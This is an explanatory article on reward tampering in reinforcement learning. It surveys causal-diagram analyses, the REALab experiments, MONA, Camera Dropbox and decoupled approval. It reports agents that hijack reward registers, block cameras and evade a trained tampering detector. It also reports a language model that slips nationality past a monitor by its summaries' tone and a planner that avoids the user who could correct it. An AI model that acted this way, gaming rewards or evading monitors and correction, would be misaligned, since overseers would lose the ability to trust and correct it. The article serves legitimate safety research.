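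An offset describes how much tampering changes the feedback, but not which part of the system the agent interferes with or how to remove the incentive to tamper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019, revised 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to show both. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. Solid arrows show what can influence what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

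In this account, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause it and the event increases its observed reward. On the diagram, that requires a directed path from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If every path from a node to the rewards runs through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to get better information from it.

If there is no path, there is no incentive, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow only means that one thing *can* depend on another.

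Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to separate two problems. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes its reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its score directly. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule intact but changes the information the rule receives. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

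Their example for both is a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, so the true reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

In the version for reward-function tampering, two tiles hold the weights for rocks and diamonds. Each weight switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. A third tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets the weights the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start reversed, so the agent is at first rewarded for rocks. An optimal agent that maximises observed reward sets both weights to +1 and pushes everything it can into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the true reward is 0.

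In the version for input tampering, the agent and its reward function see only four tiles near the agent. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Because it shares the camera with its reward function, the fake diamonds also block its own view. Everitt and colleagues note that this discourages input tampering somewhat, but not if the reward function has its own camera.

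The definition of reward-function tampering depends on the designers' decision to count particular tiles as the reward function. In an ordinary model of the grid, stepping on those tiles is the same as any other move.

### Optimising the current reward function

One remedy is to have the agent judge its future by the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent at step *k* adds up *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ), the reward that each future state *S*ₜ will earn under the function *Θ*ₜ in force at that time. An agent that optimises its current reward function adds up *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₖ) instead. Rewriting the function no longer raises the total, because the agent scores its plans with the current version. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could change any part of their own code.

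If the agent's reward function changes, the agent will follow the new function from then on and may undo its earlier work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then spend time pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to plan when its reward function may change.

A planner that anticipates a change to its reward function has a reason to prevent it, because its later self will then keep pursuing its current goal. In the grid, this remedy stops the agent from tampering with the reward weights, but the agent also gathers rocks and avoids the user, who therefore cannot correct the reward function.

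A planner that ignores the change acts as though it would always follow its current function, so it has no reason to bring about an update or to resist one. In the grid, it heads for the rocks, and the direct route takes it over the user's tile. The weights change, and it gathers diamonds instead. It ends up gathering the right objects because the user happens to be on the way, and it would not make a detour to be corrected.

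Both results depend on assumptions about the reward function. It must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, and the reward for a state must depend only on that state, not on the reward function in force at the time. For the planner that anticipates change, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. These assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. For example, if people can inspect the agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

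Everitt and colleagues argue that the choice between the two planners depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more in a given application than letting the user change it. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also cannot prepare for them, so it may act now in ways that turn out badly under the updated function.

### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot steer

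An agent that expects to learn more about its goal could prepare for several possible outcomes, but there is a risk that it will steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who chooses between two careers by asking one parent for advice. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1, because banking is the easier goal to achieve.

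Suppose a child takes its career goal from whichever parent it asks. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's behaviour changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable.

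An agent can have a reason to tamper with its reward even when the process that sets the reward is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

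They therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment and the agent's experience only provides evidence about it. In the career example, this holds if the parents always agree, because asking either one then only reveals an answer that was already fixed.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and updates its beliefs about it from what the user says and does. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user's tile as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It has no reason to falsify the user's data, because false data would mislead it about the reward function it is trying to maximise.

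Direct learning requires the designer to specify in advance how likely each piece of user data is under each possible reward function. The agent cannot learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that many common choices for this assumption do not depend on the current state, although the reliability of tampered feedback does. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or believe corrupted data. The 2017 result about agents that treat reward as evidence shows how severe the problem can be, since such an agent, with nothing to check the readings against, can do as badly as one that simply maximises them.

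The counterfactual approach avoids that assumption. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, then maximises that function in the real world. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the weights to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Tampering with the actual weights would not change its goal.

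This approach needs a model of how users update the reward function that is accurate in both the actual world and the imagined one. It can also make the agent ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Both approaches can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a reason to gather information about the user's wishes. Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as one way this could go wrong.

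### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Fixing the reward function or learning it perfectly doesn't help against a fake diamond on the lens, because the function is working properly on false input. Everitt and colleagues take their main remedy from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans with a model of its environment has to track where the diamonds really are to predict what it will see later. If it tapes a picture to its own lens, its model should register that no diamond has moved, so a reward computed from the model's internal state would not go up.

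The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. A model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old encoding would then reward the opposite behaviour. As before, only an agent that anticipates such changes has a reason to prevent its model from being retrained. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, or its beliefs will not track that progress. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can game it by adopting them.

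A simpler solution, in principle, is to make the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations. It can then reward one particular sequence of moves that does the task, such as one step up, then right, then stop. But anyone who could write that reward function could write the policy directly.

### What an objective leaves out

These arguments all start from the agent's objective and work out what it would do. Uesato and colleagues instead start from a learning algorithm's code and ask what, if anything, the algorithm maximises. They treat the algorithm as a random process that produces a series of policies and define two properties. An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if its policies settle on one that is best according to the supervisor's true approval. It has aligned update incentives if, in every state, its average update does not reduce expected true approval.

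The distinction matters because algorithms with the same objective can learn different behavior. Uesato and colleagues constructed a two-state example in which two versions of one algorithm received the same feedback and differed only in update size, but only one learned to tamper. An analysis of the objective alone could not have distinguished the two versions.

Everitt and colleagues meet the same problem when they write their agents as pseudo-code. A direct learner has to score each imagined future by what it would have learned along the way. The obvious way to program one is to estimate the intended reward function from the data so far and score future plans with that estimate, which instead produces a planner that ignores future changes to its goal. Everitt and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that standard algorithms differ in this respect without anyone intending it. Q-learning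 may ignore future changes to its reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a close relative that learns from the actions it actually takes, may take them into account.

Uesato and colleagues prove their main results for simple cases, which assume additive corruption and, for Q-learning, a separate stored value for every state and action. Their proofs do not cover how a neural network would generalise from one state to another. Diagrams are much easier to apply to a new design than an analysis of the algorithm, and they show which assumptions the design depends on.

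### Which remedies have met an embedded testbed

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues tested ordinary reward learning (with and without a penalty for detected tampering), learning from approval, decoupled approval, and imitation of a demonstrator. They did not test the remedies from the causal-diagram analysis. Kumar and colleagues hope others will use REALab to try algorithms including current-reward-function optimisation, counterfactual methods, and learning from inferred preferences.

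Part of the obstacle is that a two-block register holds one number, while an agent that optimises its current reward function needs the whole function to score imagined states. A designer could instead have the agent fit a reward model to the readings. But a model fitted to tampered readings would probably assign high rewards to states in which the block is out of place, so an agent planning with that model would return to the block.

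Kumar and colleagues observe that, besides being larger, the register would need to allow richer kinds of tampering, such as raising the reward only for particular observations or actions. A constant shift of the whole reward function, like the one a displaced base block causes, would hardly affect what the agent learned.

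## How tampering is measured apart from task success

An agent can get a low true return because it lacks skill or because it tampers with its reward, and the return alone doesn't distinguish the two. In Unlock Door, an agent that ends the episode with a single apple may have learned little more than how to walk, or it may move competently, go straight to a register and spend the episode carrying it around. More training might fix the first problem but would probably make the second worse.

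*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies sensor tampering in a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in more. The observed reward is 1 for each box, while the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for every later one. Ignoring a penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent that pushes in one box gets an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while an agent that blocks the camera and pushes in two gets an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

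| What the agent does | Observed return | True return | Observed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushes in no box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pushes in one box, as intended | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blocks the camera and pushes in both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Experimenters need both the true return and the difference between the observed and true returns to tell apart an agent that does its job, one that does nothing, and one that blocks the camera. The true return is 0 for both the idle agent and the one that blocks the camera, while the difference is 0 for both the idle agent and the one that does its job.

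### The gap between writing and reading

In REALab, Kumar and colleagues measure the true return and, separately, the gap between the value written to a register and the value later read from it. Uesato and colleagues count an episode as tampering if this gap exceeds 10.0 in the feedback register at any point. An agent's tampering rate is the share of its episodes that meet this condition. They measured this rate over 5,000 episodes after training and averaged it over two training runs.

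The rule is simple, but it ignores how long tampering lasts and leaves out smaller displacements. A hard kick to the offset block, which the next write undoes, counts the same as a base block that stays out of place until the end. A lasting displacement of 9 does not count, although over 100 steps it would add 900 to the observed return. These omissions probably mattered little for the agents that tampered most, since Uesato and colleagues mention that returns for their ordinary reward learner were roughly 300 times larger than in the secure version of the task.

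The threshold also suits some kinds of feedback better than others. In a reward register, a gap of 1 equals the reward from one extra small apple. In a demonstration register, the same gap can corrupt the demonstrated action, and the episode would still count as clean.

Detecting tampering also depends on which register the experimenters check. For an agent that learns from ordinary rewards, the feedback provider reads a meter showing the score so far and writes the increase since the last step into the feedback register. The meter's value also sits in a register that the agent can push. Suppose the agent shifts the meter's base block so that the score reads 20 too high. The provider calculates an increase of 20 and writes it to the feedback register, where the agent reads 20. The reward is false, but the feedback register shows no gap between the value written and the value read. Kumar and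 colleagues' measure applies to any register, so it would reveal the displacement if experimenters checked the meter, but not if they checked only the feedback register.

### Reading the two measures together

| True return | Corruption | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent learned the task and mostly left the registers alone. |
| High | High | The agent does the task but also tampers when it is convenient, or it disturbs feedback that it does not need. |
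| Low | High | The agent learned to tamper instead of doing the task, or accidents spoiled the feedback it needed to learn. |
| Low | Low | The agent learned neither the task nor how to tamper. |

High return and high corruption can occur together. Kumar and colleagues note that corruption may affect only feedback that is irrelevant to learning the task. Tampering can also take so little time that the agent still completes the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a simulated agent internal needs, a reward for relieving them, and an action that resets them at once. The best policies Metoyer computed for this setting use the reset once or twice per episode and still reach the goal. A yes-or-no tampering label for each episode would not distinguish these policies from one that uses the reset constantly.

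Corruption may cause an agent's low return without being its aim, even though low return with high corruption is the pattern that looks most like tampering. This is probably true of Uesato and colleagues' two imitation agents, whose weak results they blamed on displaced registers. When the demonstrations came through registers instead of a secure channel, one agent's return fell to roughly half and the other's to a quarter. These agents had little to gain from garbled demonstrations, which mainly stopped them from learning.

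A low tampering rate can be misleading when the agent also does badly at the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval signal in the Camera Dropbox gridworld with one from a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. Its true return averaged −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets by letting all 50 steps run out. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The lack of tampering is therefore weak evidence that the training method is safe.

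### A baseline with nothing to gain

Uesato and colleagues use the non-embedded agent as the baseline for what counts as "high" or "low". It acts in the same room with the same registers, but it learns from the true reward through a secure channel, so moving a block cannot raise the reward it learns from. In Unlock Door it earned a mean true return of 14.8, yet it still pushed the gap past 10 in 6% of its episodes.

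The blocks are probably just in the way sometimes, since this agent has no reason to seek out or avoid a register. Kumar and colleagues add that random exploratory actions can corrupt a register, and that in some environments corruption may happen by default. An agent with no incentive to tamper should therefore have a tampering rate of around 6% in this room, and requiring 0% would mean rejecting a good training method.

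When Uesato and colleagues penalized the non-embedded agent for detected tampering, its tampering rate fell from 6% to 2%. Its return fell by 0.4 to 14.4, which is within the variation between training runs. So the agent could avoid most of the disturbances with little or no loss in task performance. Removing the incentive to tamper is not enough for this, because the agent also needs an incentive to stay away from the registers. The approval signal in the main experiments gave no such incentive, so Uesato and colleagues hoped only that their agents would not pursue corruption.

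The baseline is subtracted by eye. If an agent disturbs registers in 12% of episodes, about 6 points would be expected from clumsiness, and the other 6 need an explanation. Small differences from the baseline don't, because the rate varied by less than 3 points between training runs for most agents. The two imitation agents, when trained through a secure channel, had a rate of 8%, which is within that variation of the baseline. The ordinary reward learner's rate was 78%, which is far too high to be explained by variation between runs.

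The baseline holds only for one task and one arrangement of the room. In the simpler Seek-Avoid task, the non-embedded agent's rate was 1%, so a 6% rate that would be unremarkable in Unlock Door would be suspicious in Seek-Avoid. The comparison also works best when the agents take similar routes, because a less skilled agent that wanders for longer may bump into more blocks for reasons unrelated to its incentives. It is fair to assume similar routes for the agents that learn from approval, because their approval scores come from the non-embedded agent's estimates of which actions are good.

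### Accident and intent

Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions a register needs to work. An agent that pushes a block aside on its way to an apple can leave it in the same place, with the same gap, as an agent that pushes it to raise its reward. They can measure how much corruption a policy causes and of what kind, so they recommend judging a training method by its corruption and performance together, compared with a baseline.

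Comparing the rate of disturbed registers with a baseline supports claims about training methods over many episodes, but not about a particular episode. If one method leads to disturbed registers in most episodes and another, in the same room, in 6%, the difference is good evidence that the first gives the agent a reason to disturb them. For the agent whose registers were disturbed in 12% of episodes, about half of those disturbances would be expected from the baseline alone, but the comparison can't identify which ones.

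The direction of the gap helps distinguish accidents from learned tampering. Accidental knocks should lower a reading about as often as they raise it, whereas an agent that has learned to exploit the register should mostly raise it. A more convincing test is to change the supposed cause of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes.

Farquhar and colleagues did this in a loan task. A language model summarises a loan application and then decides from its own summary whether to accept. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The experimenters built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A decision earns +1 if it matches the rewarded one and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning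 scored higher, which suggested that its summaries were leaking nationality even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The experimenters then changed only the nationality in each application. The model's score dropped sharply, so its decisions did depend on nationality, which it had been conveying through the tone of its summaries.

Comparison with a non-embedded agent is a rougher version of the same test. The experimenters keep the room and blocks the same but remove the payoff for moving the blocks. This requires training a new agent, whereas Farquhar and colleagues could intervene on one that was already trained. Two separately trained agents may differ in skill and habits as well as in what they gain from a register.

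### What other testbeds count

Few testbeds have a register that lets experimenters compare the value written with the value read. In text versions of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) compares the observed reward with the hidden performance score. This comparison does not require knowing how the agent raised its reward, but it does not distinguish reward gaming from tampering, because in several of the tasks the two scores differ by design and nothing corrupts the signal. REALab's accurate feedback assumption rules out such differences. A difference of zero does not guarantee success. In the tomato-watering task, one model scored 5.01 on both measures, although the hidden maximum is about 15.

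Camera Dropbox has so few possible outcomes that experimenters can sort whole episodes into failure, intended behaviour and reward hacking. For the ordinary reinforcement learner, Heath reports 0.7% failure, 7.7% intended behaviour and 91.5% reward hacking. Sorting distinguishes failure from intended behaviour, which a tampering rate alone does not, but experimenters must define hacking beforehand. If they define it as pushing in a second box, an agent that blocks the camera and then pushes in only one box counts as well behaved. In REALab, an agent might gather most of the apples and throw a register on the way, which would not fit neatly into any of the three groups.

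Where tampering is a separate action, experimenters can count how often the agent uses it. In a second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) found that agents late in training used a reset action on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven available actions. By that standard the agents were avoiding it, but when the same action did nothing, agents used it on only 0.004% of steps. Task performance confounds both comparisons, because the agents with a working reset mostly failed at the task and kept acting half at random, whereas the others had learned the task and had no steps to waste. Counts per episode are worse, because failing agents have longer episodes and so more chances to use the reset.

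Metoyer puts more weight on the damage to the task than on how often agents use the reset. Agents solved the task in all 20 training runs without a working reset, but in only 4 of 20 with one. Even a perfect count of resets would cover only the form of tampering that the designers had made into an action. An agent that found another way to change its reward would have a reset usage rate of zero.

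## What reward-driven agents did in REALab

In November 2020, Uesato and colleagues published what they believed were the first experiments on whether neural-network agents learn to tamper with their feedback. They trained agents on Unlock Door with several methods, using the same room and registers for each, and compared true returns and tampering rates.

Most of the agents used R2D2, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network with memory. The policy-gradient agents used PPO, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps, favouring actions that did better than expected. Eighty copies of each agent acted in parallel for eight hours, or about 100 million steps in all, except that the agent that learned from ordinary rewards trained for 24 hours. Many agents stopped improving well before the end. The results compare the methods' final performance, not how quickly they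 learn.

| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded agent | true reward, secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward learner | reward, through a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward learner with detector | reward minus a tampering penalty, through a register | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | approval, through a register | 26% | 9.5 |
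| Approval, policy gradient | approval, through a register | 18% | 13.4 |
| Offline imitation | demonstrations, secure channel | 8% | 14.0 |
| DAgger (imitation) | demonstrations, secure channel | 8% | 14.0 |

### The ordinary reward learner

The ordinary reward learner earned a true return of 1.0, the value of one small apple. Kumar and colleagues report that it ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them around.

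It also failed to do the task in the other 22% of episodes. If it had matched the non-embedded agent in those episodes, they alone would have raised its mean return above 3. Perhaps it went for the registers in these episodes too but never produced a gap of more than 10.

Agents that tampered had little to gain from the apples. Their observed returns were roughly 300 times the normal size, so collecting every apple as well would have added only about a third of 1%. If collecting the apples took even 1% of the steps an agent could have spent tampering, its observed return would have fallen. Taking the large apple would also have lowered the return, because it ended the episode.

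The agent probably kept carrying blocks because the corruption grows with distance. It could have pushed the base block once and then collected apples while the false readings continued, but each further unit that the base block moves raises every remaining reading by 1, while a small apple adds 1 only once. An agent holding a block can therefore almost always gain more by moving it than by looking for apples. Even when it cannot move the block any further, a reward of 1 among returns in the thousands is a weak signal for a neural network to learn from.

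Nobody showed the agent how to tamper, and deep reinforcement learning systems, as Rohin Shah notes, learn mainly from experience rather than by reasoning. The agent therefore had to tamper by accident before it could learn to repeat it. Such accidents would have been common early in training, when an agent moves much more erratically, since even the fully trained non-embedded agent sometimes knocked a register out of place. Some accidents raise the reading, which the learning algorithm treats as higher reward, so it makes the movements that led there more likely.

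The 78% figure is rough because the ordinary reward learner's tampering rate varied by 20% across its three runs. Most of the other agents had two runs. Uesato and colleagues think the enormous returns made training unstable. The main finding still holds, since even at 20 points below its average, the agent would have tampered nearly ten times as often as the non-embedded agent. A lack of training doesn't explain its low return, since it trained three times as long as the others.

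*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* reports the same behaviour in other simulators from DDQN, another form of Q-learning, and TD3, a method for continuous movements such as those of a robot arm. The tests covered seven tasks in which the agent could raise its observed reward at the expense of the true one. Each agent started from networks trained on data free of such behaviour, so it had a reasonable estimate of the value of the intended task. Both algorithms still learned to exploit the faulty reward when they kept training on it.

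### Approval without decoupling

Two of the agents learned from approval, which they optimised myopically, picking the action with the highest score at each step. Uesato and colleagues took the approval scores from the non-embedded agent's network, which estimates the long-run value *Q*(*s*, *k*) of each action *k* in state *s*. The score for an action was its value minus the average value of all the actions available:

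*δ*(*s*, *k*) = *Q*(*s*, *k*) − average of *Q*(*s*, ·).

A positive score means the action is better than average in that state. The agent requested feedback on the action it was taking and read it from the register after moving.

These agents did much better than the ordinary reward learner. They mostly gathered apples, and they tampered if and only if they came across a register on the way. In one episode, the agent collects apples until it comes across a register, throws the register so that the reading jumps, and goes back to the task. In others, it spins around or carries the register along. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in an agent that learned from value advice, an estimate of the total future reward from an action.

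The pattern follows from myopic optimisation. Suppose that throwing a block adds 8 to the next reading, a step towards an apple has an approval of 0.4, and walking towards a register or throwing one has an approval of −0.3.

| Where the agent is | Action | Approval | Corruption at the next reading | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three steps from a register | walk towards the register | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
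| three steps from a register | walk towards an apple | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| beside a register | throw the register | −0.3 | 8 | 7.7 |
| beside a register | walk towards an apple | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent that considers only its next reading never heads for the register, because the first step towards it gives a lower reading than a step towards an apple. Once it reaches the register while collecting apples, throwing the block is by far its best action. An agent that adds up future readings would walk to the register from three steps away, since it gives up only 0.7 on each step and gains at least 8 at the end.

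The same reasoning suggests why the approval agents returned to the task afterwards. A displaced base block shifts every score equally, so the action with the highest true approval still has the highest observed approval, at least when the agent cannot tamper any further.

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", later named these two cases multi-step and single-step reward hacks. The training method it describes is much like the one used for these agents. It defines a multi-step reward hack as a strategy that earns a high return although the designer would not want it, and in which at least two steps were jointly necessary but individually insufficient. Walking across the room to throw a register is a multi-step hack, while throwing a register that is already at hand takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a myopic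 agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward but none of the later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control them all. They state that their method cannot solve single-step hacks, and the approval agents in REALab show the single-step tampering that remains when the multi-step incentive is gone.

The amount of tampering that remains depends on the room's layout. After subtracting the non-embedded agent's 6% rate, about 20 percentage points of tampering remain for approval Q-learning and 12 for the policy gradient, but these figures come from a single room. Both rates would probably fall towards the baseline if the registers stood in a far corner, and would probably rise if one stood in the doorway to the large apple. Uesato and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the figures. They think myopic optimisation may be enough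 on its own when every opportunity to tamper lies far from the best route through the task.

The researchers also tested worlds where an agent cannot avoid corruption by sticking to its task. They randomly generated 1,000 small problems, each with ten states and four actions. Each state had its own corruption offset, on a larger scale than the rewards, and each action led to a random mixture of states. The approval policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's true return in only 35% of the problems.

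A second difficulty is that an "action" can be large. In REALab it is a small movement, but a person scoring a real system's behaviour would find it more natural to judge bigger units, such as an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out. One instruction could contain the whole trip to the register, so looking only one step ahead would no longer keep the agent away from it.

Tampering probably doesn't account for all of the return the approval agents lost. In Unlock Door, the policy-gradient agent tampered in 18% of episodes and earned 13.4, while the Q-learning agent tampered in 26% and earned 9.5. In Seek-Avoid, the non-embedded agent earned 14.1. The approval Q-learning agent earned only 10.0 there while tampering in just 1% of episodes, though its return varied more between runs than any other agent's. Some of its shortfall in Unlock Door therefore probably comes from how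 poorly Q-learning works with approval scores, and would remain even if the agent couldn't tamper with the registers.

### Penalising detected tampering

An obvious alternative is to keep ordinary rewards and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues first trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled episodes from ordinary reward learners, which tampered, and from non-embedded agents, which mostly did not. They then trained a new agent on the true reward minus a penalty proportional to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability passed 0.5.

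In an earlier test on an ordinary reward learner whose episodes it had not trained on, the detector caught every episode with tampering. It fired in 98% of all that agent's episodes, while such agents tampered in 78% on average. Either this agent tampered more than most, or the detector also fired on some episodes that stayed under the threshold of 10. The detector does not seem to have been over-cautious in general, since it never cut an episode short when the non-embedded agent trained with the same penalty.

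When the reward was stored in a register, the penalty failed. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes and earned a true return of 1.2. It did not do meaningfully better than the agent without a penalty, though it took longer to reach that result. It eventually learned to move the blocks in a different way from earlier agents, which the detector did not reliably recognise. In 46% of all episodes it tampered without setting off the detector, so more than half of its tampering went unpunished.

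The test on the held-out agent could not have predicted this, because that agent had never trained against the detector and had no reason to look different from the examples. Training against a detector favours any behaviour with high observed reward. The penalty removes the kinds of tampering that the detector recognises, but the kinds it misses earn as much observed reward as before.

With stakes like those in Unlock Door, the detector has to be almost perfect. Suppose an honest episode yields an observed return of 1, an undetected tampering episode yields 300, and a detected one yields 0 because it ends at once. Tampering then has the higher expected return whenever more than 1 attempt in 300 escapes detection. Penalizing detected tampering with a return of −3 raises this threshold only to about 1 in 76.

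Kumar and colleagues hold that a penalty is a solution by itself only if it catches every form of tampering. Uesato and colleagues agree that a detector with no false negatives would be enough, but expect an agent to exploit any loophole. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that language models training on coding tasks also learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting the monitors' systematic flaws.

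The penalty did work on the non-embedded agent, which became more careful around the blocks and had nothing to gain from evading the detector. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with a training method that does not reward tampering.

Designers can also leave the detector out of training and use it only to check the agent before deployment. This avoids training the agent to evade the detector, but if the check finds tampering, the designers have to discard the agent.

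Uesato and colleagues worry more about a case where the detector catches tampering early in training and the agent later learns to evade it. The designers would see fewer alarms and conclude that the penalty had worked. If the REALab experimenters had relied on the detector alone, they would have missed 46 of every 84 tampering episodes.

### Imitation learners and spoiled demonstrations

An imitation learner should have the least reason to tamper. Its feedback is the action a demonstrator would take, and training makes the agent more likely to take that action. Pushing a register block changes which action the agent copies, but the feedback contains no score that pushing the block could raise.

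Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of imitation agent. In offline imitation, the demonstrator chooses every action during training, and the agent acts only during evaluation. In DAgger, the agent's own policy chooses 90% of the actions during training and the demonstrator chooses the rest, but the agent is still trained to copy what the demonstrator would do. This teaches the agent what to do in situations its own mistakes lead to.

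Kumar and colleagues did not see their imitation learner tamper, which fits this reasoning. When demonstrations came through registers, Uesato and colleagues found that DAgger earned about half of its secure-channel return and offline imitation a quarter. This does not contradict the reasoning, because an agent with no incentive to corrupt its feedback can still learn badly from feedback corrupted by accident.

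Uesato and colleagues' explanation, that displaced blocks corrupted the demonstrations, fits DAgger better than offline imitation. A half-trained DAgger agent chooses its own movements and will often bump into blocks, whereas in offline imitation a competent demonstrator does the moving and should bump into them less. Yet offline imitation lost more performance, possibly because errors in the demonstrations compound. A few wrong demonstrations lead the agent into situations that the demonstrator never visited, and it has had no practice in getting out of them. Uesato and colleagues report returns for these agents but not tampering rates, and say the matter needs more careful study.

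A better encoding might restore most of the lost return, but it would not address the harder case left for future work, in which the agent's behaviour influences the demonstrator. For example, a person who watches an assistant struggle may start to demonstrate something easier.

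## Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one taken

The approval agents in REALab threw a register block when one lay within reach. They asked for a score on the action they were taking and read the score after taking it, so throwing the block inflated the score for that throw. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to prevent this. The agent asks the supervisor about one action, carries out another, and learns only about the action it asked about.

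They introduce the idea with a simpler procedure, which they consider impractical. Before each step, the agent sends the supervisor a written description of its proposed action, and the supervisor scores it before the agent acts. The agent may still push a register, but by then it has already received the score for pushing, which is low because pushing blocks doesn't gather apples.

The procedure is impractical because the agent has to wait for an answer at every step. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* uses the example of an assistant that learns from a file of its user's ratings. Nobody can ask the user about every action, and the assistant has to try some actions to learn. In ordinary deep reinforcement learning, the score therefore arrives after the action, which may already have changed the file to show a perfectly satisfied user.

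Decoupled approval can use late scores. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out the first and asks about the second. Suppose it pushes a block 5% of the time in some state. It then pushes one on 5% of the steps where it asks about pushing and on 5% of the steps where it asks about walking to an apple. Both questions get inflated answers equally often, so the inflation doesn't favour either action.

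Parts of this idea are older. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which learn from a supervisor's opinion of an action they may not have taken. The 2017 work on corrupted reward channels went further by having agents learn about randomly chosen states. Uesato and colleagues instead use feedback about the current state, since feedback is more useful when it concerns situations the agent meets. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as closely related to Counterfactual Oracles, a design for question-answering systems in which answers that people read are never used for training.

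### The policy-gradient version

Each step of training runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy *π* and, separately, a query *k* from the same policy.
3. It carries out *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. The agent then reads *d̃* = *c*(*s′*, *k*, *δ*(*s*, *k*)), the supervisor's score for *k* after any corruption.
4. It changes the parameters of its policy by *α* *d̃* ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*).

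In the last line, *α* is the step size and ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*) is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. The higher the score, the harder the update pushes the policy towards *k*. The action *a* does not appear in the update and matters only because it helps to determine *s′*. Setting *k* = *a* in the second line gives the ordinary approval method.

The earlier example, in which an agent can work (approval 3) or tamper (approval 1), shows the difference. Working leads to the corrupt state 10% of the time, and tampering leads to it 60% of the time. The corrupt state adds 5 to any score. Suppose the agent currently tampers on 20% of steps.

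| | Score for working | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 3 | 1 |
| Average observed, when the agent asks about the action it takes | 3.5 | 4.0 |
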